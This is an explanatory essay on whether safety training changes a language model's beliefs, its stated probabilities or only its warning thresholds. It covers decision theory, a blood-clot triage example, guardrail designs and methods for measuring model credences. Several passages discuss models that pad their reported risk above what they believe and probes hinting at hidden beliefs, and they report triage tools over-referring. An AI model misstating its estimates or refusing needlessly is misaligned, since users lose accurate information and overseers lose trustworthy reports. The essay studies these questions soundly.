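# Does safety training change what a language model believes, or only what it does?

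## Beliefs, reports and actions, and how training shapes them

Safety training is the part of a language model's training that rewards it for avoiding harm. Developers use it to get models to refuse dangerous requests, add warnings and send people to professionals. It clearly changes behaviour, but it is harder to tell whether it also changes belief, so that the trained model thinks bad outcomes are more likely than the evidence warrants.

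Suppose a user writes that her calf has been sore and a little swollen since a long flight. The model replies that there is about a 10% chance of a blood clot and that she should see a doctor today. Before safety training, it would have told her to rest the leg and wait. Training could have changed the model's credence, meaning its degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. It could have changed the report, which is the probability the model states and may differ from its credence. Or it could have changed only the action, in this case the recommendation to see a doctor.

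If training changed only the action, the user can still rely on the 10% estimate. If she lives four hours from the nearest clinic, for example, she can weigh the estimate against the distance and overrule the advice. A padded report prevents this. If the model's credence is 10% but it reports 30%, she will decide badly even if she reasons well, because she counts caution twice, once in the inflated number and again when she decides how small a risk is worth the trip. The accurate estimate is still in the model, though, and a different question might elicit it.

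If a model's credence is distorted, it has no accurate estimate to recover. The error also affects every other decision that depends on the same belief, such as which test to order first. It may not make the model more cautious. Suppose a model overrates both the danger of the clot and the danger of bleeding from the drug that treats clots. The first error favors giving the drug and the second favors withholding it, so we can't predict which treatment the model will recommend.

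Some philosophers doubt that a language model has credences at all. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a belief is defective if it is false, while the internal states of a pure text predictor are defective only if they predict text badly. They allow that later training that rewards truthfulness could turn such states into beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a model's answers fit a consistent credence. They took 500 cases from each of three domains (kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social-science experiments), gave each model 16 different questions and decisions about every case, and checked whether a single hidden number per case could predict the answers. That number ranked held-out answers correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time for highly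 capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. This is enough to speak of a capable model's credence as the number that best explains its answers, without settling whether the model has a mind.

The probability that a researcher elicits from a model may differ from the subjective probability that would make sense of the model's actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses a separate symbol for each and treats their agreement as something to test.

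### When a warning is worth its cost

A utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is to the agent, and costs are negative utilities. Expected utility theory combines utilities with probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to that outcome. A rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the act with the lowest expected cost when every utility is a cost.

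Let p be the model's credence that the user has a clot. A warning when there is no clot costs c_FP (a false positive, or false alarm). Silence when there is one costs c_FN (a false negative, or missed harm). Correct choices cost nothing. Then:

expected cost of warning = (1 − p) × c_FP

expected cost of silence = p × c_FN

Warning is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than p × c_FN. Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), so the model should warn if

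p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it doesn't matter whether they are measured in dollars or days of illness.

Suppose an untreated clot is 19 times as bad as a wasted appointment. The model should then warn a user when the probability of a clot is above 1/20, or 5%. Suppose also that the model is calibrated, so that events it gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, and that it sees a hundred users with calves like this one, ten of whom have clots. If it warns everyone, it causes 90 wasted appointments. If it warns no one, it misses ten clots, which is as bad as 190 wasted appointments. It should warn everyone, even though nine in ten warnings will be false alarms. Someone who counted the false alarms might wrongly conclude that the model exaggerates the danger, but caution alone doesn't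 show that its beliefs are distorted.

A triage tool that refers patients at the wrong threshold can easily appear to have poor medical judgment. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on cases written by clinicians. The tool recommended more care than necessary in 65% of nonurgent cases and too little in 52% of emergencies, though the emergency figure rests on 64 responses, and 28 of the 33 misses involved a single asthma scenario. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, suspected that the problem was the threshold rather than medical knowledge. They asked GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the tool, and several other models for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate conversation, for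 a recommendation. The high-reasoning versions gave a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency 95 to 99% of the time. When the prompt said that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini handled correctly rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

Much of the failure therefore probably came from how the tool weighed missed emergencies against false alarms. This doesn't explain all of it, because the tool caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues also found that models given no instructions about how to weigh the two errors behave as if they had their own relative weights, which vary widely between models and shift with the amount of reasoning. Not all models err towards alarm.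 In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a benchmark of respiratory questions, Grok 4.1 recommended too much care in 7% of cases and too little in 13%.

The threshold rule describes a good decision-maker, which models only approximate. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, asked six small models for a probability from the evidence alone, then asked again with stakes attached and a decision to make. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same response. The probabilities also moved by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond sampling noise, though the evidence had not changed. Stronger models do better. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning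 in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.5 both the probability and the stakes, and with reasoning switched on it reliably chose the action with the lower expected loss. Without reasoning it did so 87 to 90% of the time. The small-model results show that stakes can shift a stated probability, which is a particular concern in a model that has learned to avoid harm.

### From predicting text to pleasing raters

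In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment) and receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose that in the training text a certain question has the answer "yes" 10% of the time and "no" the rest. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q and "no" a probability of 1 − q, its average penalty is −0.1 log q − 0.9 log(1 − q). With natural logarithms, this is lowest at q = 0.1, where it is 0.33, and rises to 0.44 at q = 0.3. The average penalty also rises if q falls below 0.1.

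*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version of the argument, which concerns all the strings to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. If their combined probability is too high or too low, scaling it down or up would reduce the penalty, so a model trained to a minimum of that penalty should have little of this kind of miscalibration left. The paper also reprints OpenAI's chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning.

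Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of text, though, and text can misrepresent how often things happen. If people write about sore calves mostly when the cause was a blood clot, a model that predicts their writing perfectly will overestimate how often clots cause sore calves. A model can have this bias before any safety training, even if it is well calibrated about text.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the method that later work built on. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step still rewards good prediction, but the text to predict is now what a contractor would write. Next, the contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt,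 and a second network, the reward model, was trained to give higher scores to the answers they preferred. Finally, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more probable. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline.

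Reward models usually treat the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is an answer's score. Imagine two replies about the calf that differ only in that one says 10% and the other 30%. If 60% of raters prefer the 30% reply, perhaps because it seems more responsible, the reward model gives it a score about 0.41 higher. The calculation doesn't take into account how many such calves contain clots. Prediction training penalises a wrong probability directly, but preference training rewards accuracy only as far as raters care about it and can recognise it. A rater who reads one conversation can hardly tell a correct 10% from an incorrect 30%. Ouyang and colleagues say that their method fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

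Raters don't necessarily prefer pessimistic answers, either. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. That preference could equally favour a reply that the calf is almost certainly just strained.

The pressure towards caution comes from the harmlessness data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons at Anthropic. For one, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. For the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping with a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful reply. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. Training a reward model on a mixture of the two worked, and its scores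 became the reward for reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues warned that too much weight on avoiding harm yields "safe" replies that do not address what the person needs. *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human feedback for helpfulness but had an AI model judge harm.

Such data include attempts to get help with robberies, but few estimates of medical risk. If training on them raises the probability a model assigns to a blood clot, the model is generalising from something quite different. Both projects also trained purely helpful models alongside the helpful and harmless ones. Comparing two such models, which have the same starting point but different harmlessness training, is close to the ideal way to find out how safety training affects belief.

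### Three hypotheses

Reinforcement learning scores the text of an answer and then adjusts the whole network. If "see a doctor" earns a high score, the update can make that answer more likely by lowering the model's threshold for giving it or by raising the model's estimate of the risk. The reward is the same in both cases, so it can't by itself settle which of the following is true. The figures continue the example of the calf, where the evidence supports 10%, and assume the model began with a threshold of 20%, which corresponds to costs of 1 and 4.

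| | Credence | Threshold | Report | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 10% | 20% | 10% | rest and wait |
| Action-only hypothesis | 10% | 5% | 10% | see a doctor |
| Report hypothesis | 10% | 5% | 30% | see a doctor |
| Belief hypothesis | 30% | 20% | 30% | see a doctor |

If safety training changes only what a model does, the model's stated probabilities should be the same before and after training, and should match real outcomes no worse than before. Telling the model that the costs are 1 and 4 should bring back the advice it gave before training, at least if it follows such instructions well.

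The report hypothesis predicts that the model will state higher probabilities, especially when the number serves as a warning to someone about to take a risk. The old estimate should still show up in other measures, which might be the model's bets, the probabilities its output layer gives to "yes" and "no", or the results of a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from the model's internal activations.

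If the belief hypothesis is right, all of these should change together, along with conclusions that were not trained directly. A model that believes the probability of a clot is 30% should also expect an abnormal scan more often than the evidence warrants, and should accept bets on the scan that lose money on average. The rise should be larger for bad outcomes than for equally likely good ones, since otherwise the model has just become worse at estimating probabilities in general. A rise is a pessimistic shift only if it goes beyond the evidence, because a small increase would make a model more accurate if it underestimated the risk of clots after pre-training.

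Training can change a model's beliefs, reports and action thresholds in combination, which is perhaps more likely than changing only one. For example, it might raise the probability a model reports by 15 percentage points and its credence by 5. Recommendations alone can't show which of these changed. If a model has a credence of 10% and a threshold of 20% for recommending that a woman see a doctor, it will start recommending the visit whether training lowers the threshold to 5% or raises the credence to 30%.

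## When choices cannot distinguish pessimism from caution

The threshold rule shows exactly why a model's recommendations can't settle whether training changed its beliefs. A model should warn when the expected cost of silence, p × c_FN, is greater than the expected cost of warning, (1 − p) × c_FP. Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × c_FP gives

p / (1 − p) × c_FN / c_FP > 1.

The first fraction is the odds of harm (a probability of 10% gives odds of 1/9), and the second is the cost ratio. The choice depends only on their product, so anyone who sees just the choice can't tell how much of the product comes from belief and how much from cost.

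Suppose a model warns of a blood clot whenever the evidence supports a probability of 10% or more. It might be cautious, meaning that its credences are accurate but it treats a missed clot as nine times as bad as a false alarm. At 10%, the odds times this ratio are 1/9 × 9 = 1, the point at which warning becomes worthwhile. Or it might be pessimistic, meaning that it treats the two errors as equally bad but multiplies the odds of a clot by nine. When the evidence supports 10%, the pessimistic model's credence is 50%, which is just enough for a warning when the errors are equally bad. Assume that both models warn when the product of the odds and the ratio is exactly 1.

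| Probability the evidence supports | Cautious model's credence | Pessimistic model's credence | Odds × cost ratio, either model | What both models do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 0.09 | stay silent |
| 5% | 5% | 32% | 0.47 | stay silent |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 1 | warn |
| 20% | 20% | 69% | 2.25 | warn |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 9 | warn |

The models warn about the same patients, so observing more patients doesn't help tell them apart. A model that tripled the odds and weighed missed clots three to one would give the same warnings.

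Researchers therefore need a separate measure of a model's credences to recover its costs from its decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for a probability separately, then looked for the costs that best explained their diagnoses. Even with these probabilities, the decisions determine only ratios such as c_FN/c_FP, not the size of either cost. Any error in the stated probabilities also carries over into the estimated costs. If the cautious model reported 50% where it believed 10%, researchers would wrongly conclude that it weighed the two errors equally.

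Changing the stakes can distinguish the two models. Suppose a user tells both that a missed clot and a false alarm are equally bad because a nurse will examine the patient within the hour. The cautious model should then warn only when the evidence supports at least a 50% chance of a clot. The pessimistic model already treated the two errors as equally bad, so it still warns at 10%. If the user instead says that a missed clot is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cautious model still warns at 10%, while the pessimistic model starts to warn at about 1.2%.

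This works only if the new costs replace the old ones. Telling the models to double the cost they assign to a missed clot would double the cost ratio in both, so their choices would still match for every patient. The models must also follow the instruction, and Yamin and colleagues found that all the models they tested had trouble adopting a cost function from a prompt.

A bet on the clot can also distinguish the two models, as long as it doesn't affect the patient's care. Each model can buy a ticket for 0.30 points that returns one point if a scan finds a clot. When the evidence supports a 10% chance of a clot, the cautious model values the ticket at 0.10 points and declines it. The pessimistic model values it at 0.50 points, buys it and loses 0.20 points on average. The harm of missing a clot doesn't affect the choice, because the patient gets the scan whether or not the model buys the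 ticket.

### Deriving beliefs from preferences

In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to measure belief through bets. Caring about the event she is betting on can distort the measurement of a person's belief, so Ramsey began with what he called an ethically neutral proposition, whose truth makes no difference to her in itself. Suppose she prefers a holiday to a book, but doesn't mind whether she gets the holiday if the proposition is true and the book if it is false, or the other way round. Her credence in the proposition must be 1/2. Ramsey used such propositions like a fair coin to measure the differences between her utilities. He could then measure any other credence. If she is indifferent between a sure outcome with utility 10 and a gamble with utility 100 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, her credence in rain is 10%.

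Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave the idea its standard form. Savage distinguished states of the world (clot or no clot) from consequences (a wasted afternoon, a death), and treated an act as anything that assigns a consequence to each state. Leaving out some technical conditions, his argument has these premises:

1. The agent can rank all acts, including imaginary ones, and the ranking is consistent.
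2. Where two acts have the same consequences in some states, only the other states affect which act the agent prefers.
3. The agent ranks consequences in the same order in every state.
4. If the agent would rather bet on one event than another, changing the prize doesn't reverse the preference.

Savage proved that such an agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility with a single set of credences. Its utilities are fixed too, apart from the choice of zero and unit. This seems to solve the problem of the two models, since a full list of their preferences would include those about bets and altered stakes.

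But the proof also relies on an assumption about how to measure utility. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane pointed this out in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An act's expected utility is a sum with one term for each state, and each term is a probability times a utility.
2. Multiplying a state's probability by some positive number and dividing all the utilities in that state by the same number leaves its term unchanged.
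3. Ranking consequences in the same order in every state doesn't make a consequence equally valuable in every state.
4. The same preferences therefore fit many different credences, once the new probabilities are scaled to add up to one.

In one of their examples, someone is indifferent between three tickets. One pays a dollar if the exchange rate is 100 yen to the dollar, another if it is 125, and the third if it is 150. If a dollar is worth the same to her at every rate, she must think the three rates equally likely. If instead a yen is worth the same to her at every rate, a dollar is worth more to her when it buys more yen, and her indifference implies credences of about 41%, 32% and 27%. Her choices can't show which currency has the constant value for her. Savage's theorem delivers unique credences only because it assumes that each consequence has the same utility in every state.

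This convention matters in practice. In 1971 the economist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage about a man whose wife faces an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. He would rather win $100 if she survives than $100 if a coin lands heads, because money would mean nothing to him if she died. Savage's method would therefore put his credence in her survival above 1/2. Savage granted that the difficulty was serious, and suggested that the man could still rank imaginary outcomes, including one in which his wife dies medically and yet returns to him in good health. This rescues the theory, but such outcomes are hard to rank. The bet on the scan has the same weakness. If training has left a model placing more value on points when a patient really has a clot, it may value the ticket too highly even though its credence is accurate.

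Any test of beliefs against choices needs some assumption of this kind. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* assumes that utility can depend on the action and the patient's true state, but not on the evidence the model has seen. Otherwise, one could assign a utility of 1 to whatever the model does given each set of evidence and 0 to every other action. This would explain any behaviour without attributing any beliefs about the patient to the model.

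Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) drops Savage's division between states and consequences. Credence and utility both attach to propositions, and the utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. There is then no separate utility for each state to adjust. Even so, preferences don't fully determine credences. Suppose an agent gives harm a probability of 10% and a utility of −9, and no harm a probability of 90% and a utility of 1. For every proposition X, replace the old probability P and utility u with

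P′(X) = P(X) × (1 − u(X)/9) and u′(X) = u(X) / (1 − u(X)/9).

The credence in harm rises to 20%, its utility improves to −4.5, and the utility of no harm becomes 1.125. If everything the agent considers has a utility below 9, the ranking of all propositions stays the same, including those about accepting bets. The two agents therefore have the same preferences, even though one thinks harm is twice as likely and half as bad as the other does.

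The indeterminacy disappears if utilities have no upper or lower limit, but it's hard to see why an agent's utilities should be unlimited. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce instead proposed supplementing preferences with judgments about which of two propositions is more likely. This seems the better answer, though it gives up the hope of deriving belief from choice alone. For a language model, it means using evidence other than the model's recommendations.

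### Agents that may make mistakes

All these theories concern a rational agent. A trained model might also reason badly, which leaves an observer with even more to explain. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the problem of working out what people want from what they do. They describe an agent as a reward function, which represents its goals, together with a planner, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all of the agent's biases. Their argument begins with three premises:

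1. The observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, but nothing else about it.
2. The behaviour comes from some planner applied to some reward function.
3. For any reward function at all, there is a planner that would turn it into this behaviour.

Behaviour cannot rule out any goal, because one can always imagine a planner that ignores its reward function and simply produces that behaviour.

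Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out such an absurd planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By that measure, an agent with no goals that just acts as it does takes little more to describe than the behaviour itself, and so does a perfectly rational agent whose only goal is to do whatever it does. A realistic description of a person is longer, because it must specify her biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she would pay for chocolate. Reversing both the goals and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length. For example, a model that warns at 10% may be competently trying to prevent harm, or it may be trying to cause harm and consistently choosing the least effective means.

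Parts of this argument are less secure than others. Program length depends on the programming language, and the claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. People can also judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must share assumptions about which goals are sensible and which mistakes are normal, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

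For AI systems, the premise most open to challenge is that the observer knows only the system's behaviour. Developers know what they rewarded, and they can compare a model before and after training and inspect its activations. Asking the model what it believes helps less, because its answer is more behaviour to explain. In practice, though, a behavioural test doesn't have to rule out every bizarre agent. If a model roughly minimises expected loss and accepts the losses it is given, changing those losses will distinguish a cautious model from a pessimistic one. The test is only as reliable as those two assumptions.

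### Do unequal costs distort human beliefs?

Psychologists have had much the same argument about people. Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in Social Judgment*, asked whether biases are design flaws or design features of the mind. Their error management theory holds that when one kind of mistake was consistently more harmful during human evolution, natural selection favoured minds that lean towards the less harmful one. For example, mistaking a stick for a snake is safer than failing to recognise a real snake.

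McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, objected that the theory conflates biased behaviour with biased belief. They imagine George Clooney in a bar, where a missed opportunity is so much worse for him than a slap in the face that he will approach any woman who has at least a 1% chance of being interested. If he knows that 2% of women are interested, he should approach all of them, and he will get slapped 98% of the time even though his beliefs are accurate. McKay and Efferson also showed that modest differences in how bad the two errors are have large effects. With reliable choices, the threshold falls from 50% to 10% if a missed opportunity is nine times as bad as a slap, and raising that ratio from nine to 99 lowers it only from 10% to 1%.

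In a second model, McKay and Efferson found three changes in belief that could make someone avoid the more harmful error more often: thinking that error is more harmful than before, thinking the dangerous situation is more likely, or becoming more confident that the two errors differ in harm at all. Any one of these beliefs can even shift in the opposite direction if the others make up for it. They concluded that biased behaviour leaves beliefs "radically underdetermined".

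Researchers disagree about whether selection could favour false beliefs. Someone who hears an animal approaching is safer if she expects it too early than too late, but she is better off still with an accurate estimate and a habit of preparing early. McKay and Efferson therefore argued that biased beliefs are an advantage only if something prevents accurate ones, such as the extra brain tissue needed for the calculation. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues similarly argued in *On Evolutionary Explanations of Cognitive Biases* (2013) that the greater harm of one error is enough to explain biased behaviour but not biased belief. Johnson (2013) disagreed and gave reasons why humans would have needed to evolve biases to behave adaptively.

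Experiments on people haven't settled whether skewed choices reflect biased beliefs or caution. McKay and Efferson discuss a foraging game in which Wilke and Barrett paid people equally for each correct guess about whether the next spot would contain food. Players guessed as if food came in clusters, when it was in fact random. Although both kinds of error cost the same, these guesses don't establish a biased belief, because every guessing strategy earns the same on average when the sequence is random. A player with accurate beliefs could have guessed the same way. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) reports an experiment that varied the costs of errors and also used a prompt meant to trigger a supposed bias towards seeing agents behind events. Unequal costs changed people's choices, but the prompt had no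 detectable effect. In the accompanying model, people who interpreted evidence with a bias towards danger still tended to move towards the truth unless the bias was strong, which makes a mild bias hard to detect from choices.

Evolution may have favoured some false beliefs for other reasons. McKay and Dennett argue in *The Evolution of Misbelief* that positive illusions, which are flattering beliefs about oneself and one's prospects, are adaptive in themselves. These beliefs tend to be optimistic.

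The critics seem to have the stronger theoretical argument, and it also applies to safety training. A model that lowers its threshold for warnings can get the same reward as one that inflates the danger, without distorting other decisions that depend on the same credence. Inflated credences would need another explanation, perhaps that they are easier for a network to learn than a separate threshold. That is plausible, because nothing in the training requires the network to store its beliefs separately from how bad each error would be.

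There is also evidence that people give higher probabilities to worse outcomes. In *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (1994), the psychologist Elke Weber argued that unequal losses shape people's judgments under uncertainty, because people lean towards the less harmful error. In *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events* (2009), Harris, Corner and Hahn used scenarios that plainly showed the objective probability. They found that people judged a controllable event more likely when its consequences were extremely bad than when they were fairly neutral. Like Weber, they favoured an explanation based on unequal losses, since underestimating a grave risk is worse than overestimating it.

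The experiments show that people may state a higher probability for a more severe outcome even when the evidence is the same, but not that severity changes how likely they think the outcome is. Someone who thinks an accident has a 10% chance might say 20% because she would rather overestimate the risk than underestimate it. Language models learn from text written by people whose stated probabilities can rise with severity in this way.

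### Where to put caution in an AI system

Designers of AI systems can build caution into a system's beliefs or into how it chooses actions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that has ordinary beliefs and is pessimistic only when choosing a plan. The agent gives a probability to each of many models of the world and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. To choose an action, it collects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a number β, such as 95%, then follows the plan whose worst result across those models is best. If a human or other trusted mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, the agent lets the mentor act.

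The design is meant to prevent disasters that nobody has thought to describe. For any event that has never happened, one can imagine a model of the world that matches reality until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event occurs, this model predicts as well as the true one, so experience can't lower its probability relative to the true model's. If β is high enough, the model stays in the agent's collection, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will choose another plan or call the mentor. Cohen and Hutter proved that the chance of the agent itself causing the event for the first time is at most (1 − β) divided by the agent's initial probability for that model. If that probability was one in a thousand, β must be above 0.99999 to keep this bound below 1%.

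Someone watching this agent would probably conclude that it was convinced novelty leads to disaster, when it might give that a probability of one in a thousand. Its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less. But the guarantee covers harmless and beneficial novelties as well as disasters, and computing the agent's choices is infeasible except for very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter also mention an earlier experiment by Gaskett in which extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good.

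*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that separates the two jobs more visibly. The system, called Scientist AI, explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It can be used in a guardrail for another AI, where it estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The guardrail blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. A hospital that sets the threshold at 5% and one that sets it at 20% can both use the same estimate of 10%. If the estimate already included a safety margin, neither hospital could set its threshold sensibly without knowing the size of the margin. The proposal does build some caution into the question the guardrail considers, which is whether an action would violate any plausible interpretation of a safety rule. This raises the probability of a violation, but the estimate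 can still be accurate.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions, so the seriousness of missing a harm can't push its estimates upwards. It also treats most text as evidence that somebody wrote it, not that it is true. In principle, such a predictor could correct for the fact that people write about sore calves mainly when the cause was a clot.

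Their guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if releasing it would multiply the odds by a set factor or more. A guardrail set to block any doubling of the odds would block a rise from 10% to about 18%. It would also block a rise from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, unless the designers treated all probabilities that low as the same. The rule also assumes that silence is safe. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where it isn't need a different analysis, and the woman with the sore calf would be one of those cases.

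The proposal is still largely theoretical and has no finished method for labelling the text. Its main safety theorem concerns predictors that underestimate harm in a coordinated way. A predictor that exaggerated every danger would mostly withhold more answers, which isn't dangerous under the theorem. Only the separate argument for accuracy rules out such pessimism, but it assumes plenty of data and computing power and relies on several untested claims about how the predictor would generalise.

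A single accurate probability can also hide how little the predictor knows. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests giving the guardrail a range of probabilities and having it act on the upper end. If the threshold were 10% and the range were 2% to 15%, the guardrail would withhold the action or refer the decision to someone else. If further evidence narrowed the range to 6% to 8%, the guardrail could allow the action.

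## How to measure what a language model believes

Researchers can measure how strongly a model believes a claim by asking it to state its confidence as a number, reading the probabilities in its output layer, training a probe on its activations or inferring it from the model's choices. These measures can disagree, and each is sometimes misleading.

### Four measures and how they go wrong

A verbal probability is the number a model gives when asked how likely an event is. Researchers can collect it with little effort, even when a company keeps the model's internals secret. But it is a report, so training can change it without changing the model's credence.

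A model may also misunderstand the question. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked GPT-4o for fair betting odds on its answers to causal puzzles. The model gave odds of 1:1 for 55% of its answers, and for 81% when the question was shorter. Odds of 1:1 mean an even chance of being right, yet the model got 67% of the puzzles right and gave 40% of its answers a confidence score of at least 95. The probabilities that models state are also noisy. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models' judgments broke the rules of probability in much the same ways as people's do. When a model judged the same event repeatedly, its answers varied most for events of intermediate probability.

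Much of the research on confidence measures how sure a model is that its own answer is right, which is slightly different from how likely it thinks a clot is. *Confidence Under the Hood* (2024), for example, compares a model's internal confidence in an answer with its verbal certainty, on a scale that runs up to "completely certain". When the question is whether someone has a clot, confidence in a yes-or-no answer is easy to convert into a probability of a clot. The conversion isn't easy for advice, because a model can be 95% sure that the woman with the sore calf should see a doctor while giving a clot only a 10% chance.

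Token probabilities come from the model's output layer. A researcher might ask whether the patient has a clot, tell the model to answer yes or no, and record the probability it gives to "Yes". This is the probability that the model will say "Yes", which can differ from its credence that the patient has a clot. A model with a credence of 10% may put 99% of its probability on "No" if it has learned to give the most likely answer, or most of it on "Yes" if it has learned to err on the side of caution. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning has usually already determined the answer, so the token probability of the final word will be close to 0 or 1.

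Token probabilities can also change without new evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row and computed the full distribution over the answers at each step. A model's own answers add no evidence about the world, so a coherent forecaster would not expect its probabilities to change on average. But the models' probabilities drifted in the early rounds.

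To build a probe, researchers feed a model statements that they know to be true or false, record its internal activations, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. A probe doesn't rely on the model's words, so it might find an estimate that the model doesn't state. But the labels bring in information from outside the model, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*. Suppose researchers train a probe on a model's activations as it reads patients' notes, using scans for blood clots as labels. The probe could learn from the labels that long flights predict clots, and then detect a flight in the activations, even if the model gives the flight no weight. It would then measure what the researchers know about clots rather than what the model believes.

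Probes can also learn the wrong feature. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on plain statements often failed on negated versions of similar statements. A probe that had found the model's belief should have worked on the negated statements too.

Probes are often more accurate than a model's own answers, which has led some researchers to conclude that models lie. Kevin Liu and colleagues found other explanations in *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023). In many cases, the probes were better calibrated on statements the model was unsure about, but didn't give more answers that were both confident and correct. In other cases, probes were more accurate on some statements and direct questions on others. A gap between a probe's results and a model's answers is therefore weak evidence that the model is hiding what it believes, unless the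 gap widens with training.

The last method is to infer a credence from a model's choices. This can fail when we don't know how bad the model considers each kind of mistake, as with the cautious model whose warnings look like a pessimist's. A bet with stated payoffs is supposed to fix this, but some models seem reluctant to bet. Smolin and Wilder found that models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that didn't mention betting. If we took each refusal at face value, we would underestimate how likely these models thought the event was.

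### Are there credences to measure?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like. It should be accurate about matters the model can be expected to know. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't represent both a statement and its negation as true. It should be uniform, meaning that the same kind of representation works across subjects such as medicine and geography. And the model should use it when deciding what to do. A representation would fail this last condition if changing it had no effect on the model's advice.

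Interpretationists begin with behaviour instead. According to Goldstein and Lederman (2025), a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, defends a similar view, which he traces to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The prediction has to be based on what a reasonable agent with that information would believe and do, since a pendulum is also predictable but has no beliefs. Wilder sees no way to avoid some such standard of rationality, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires could explain any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem with goals.

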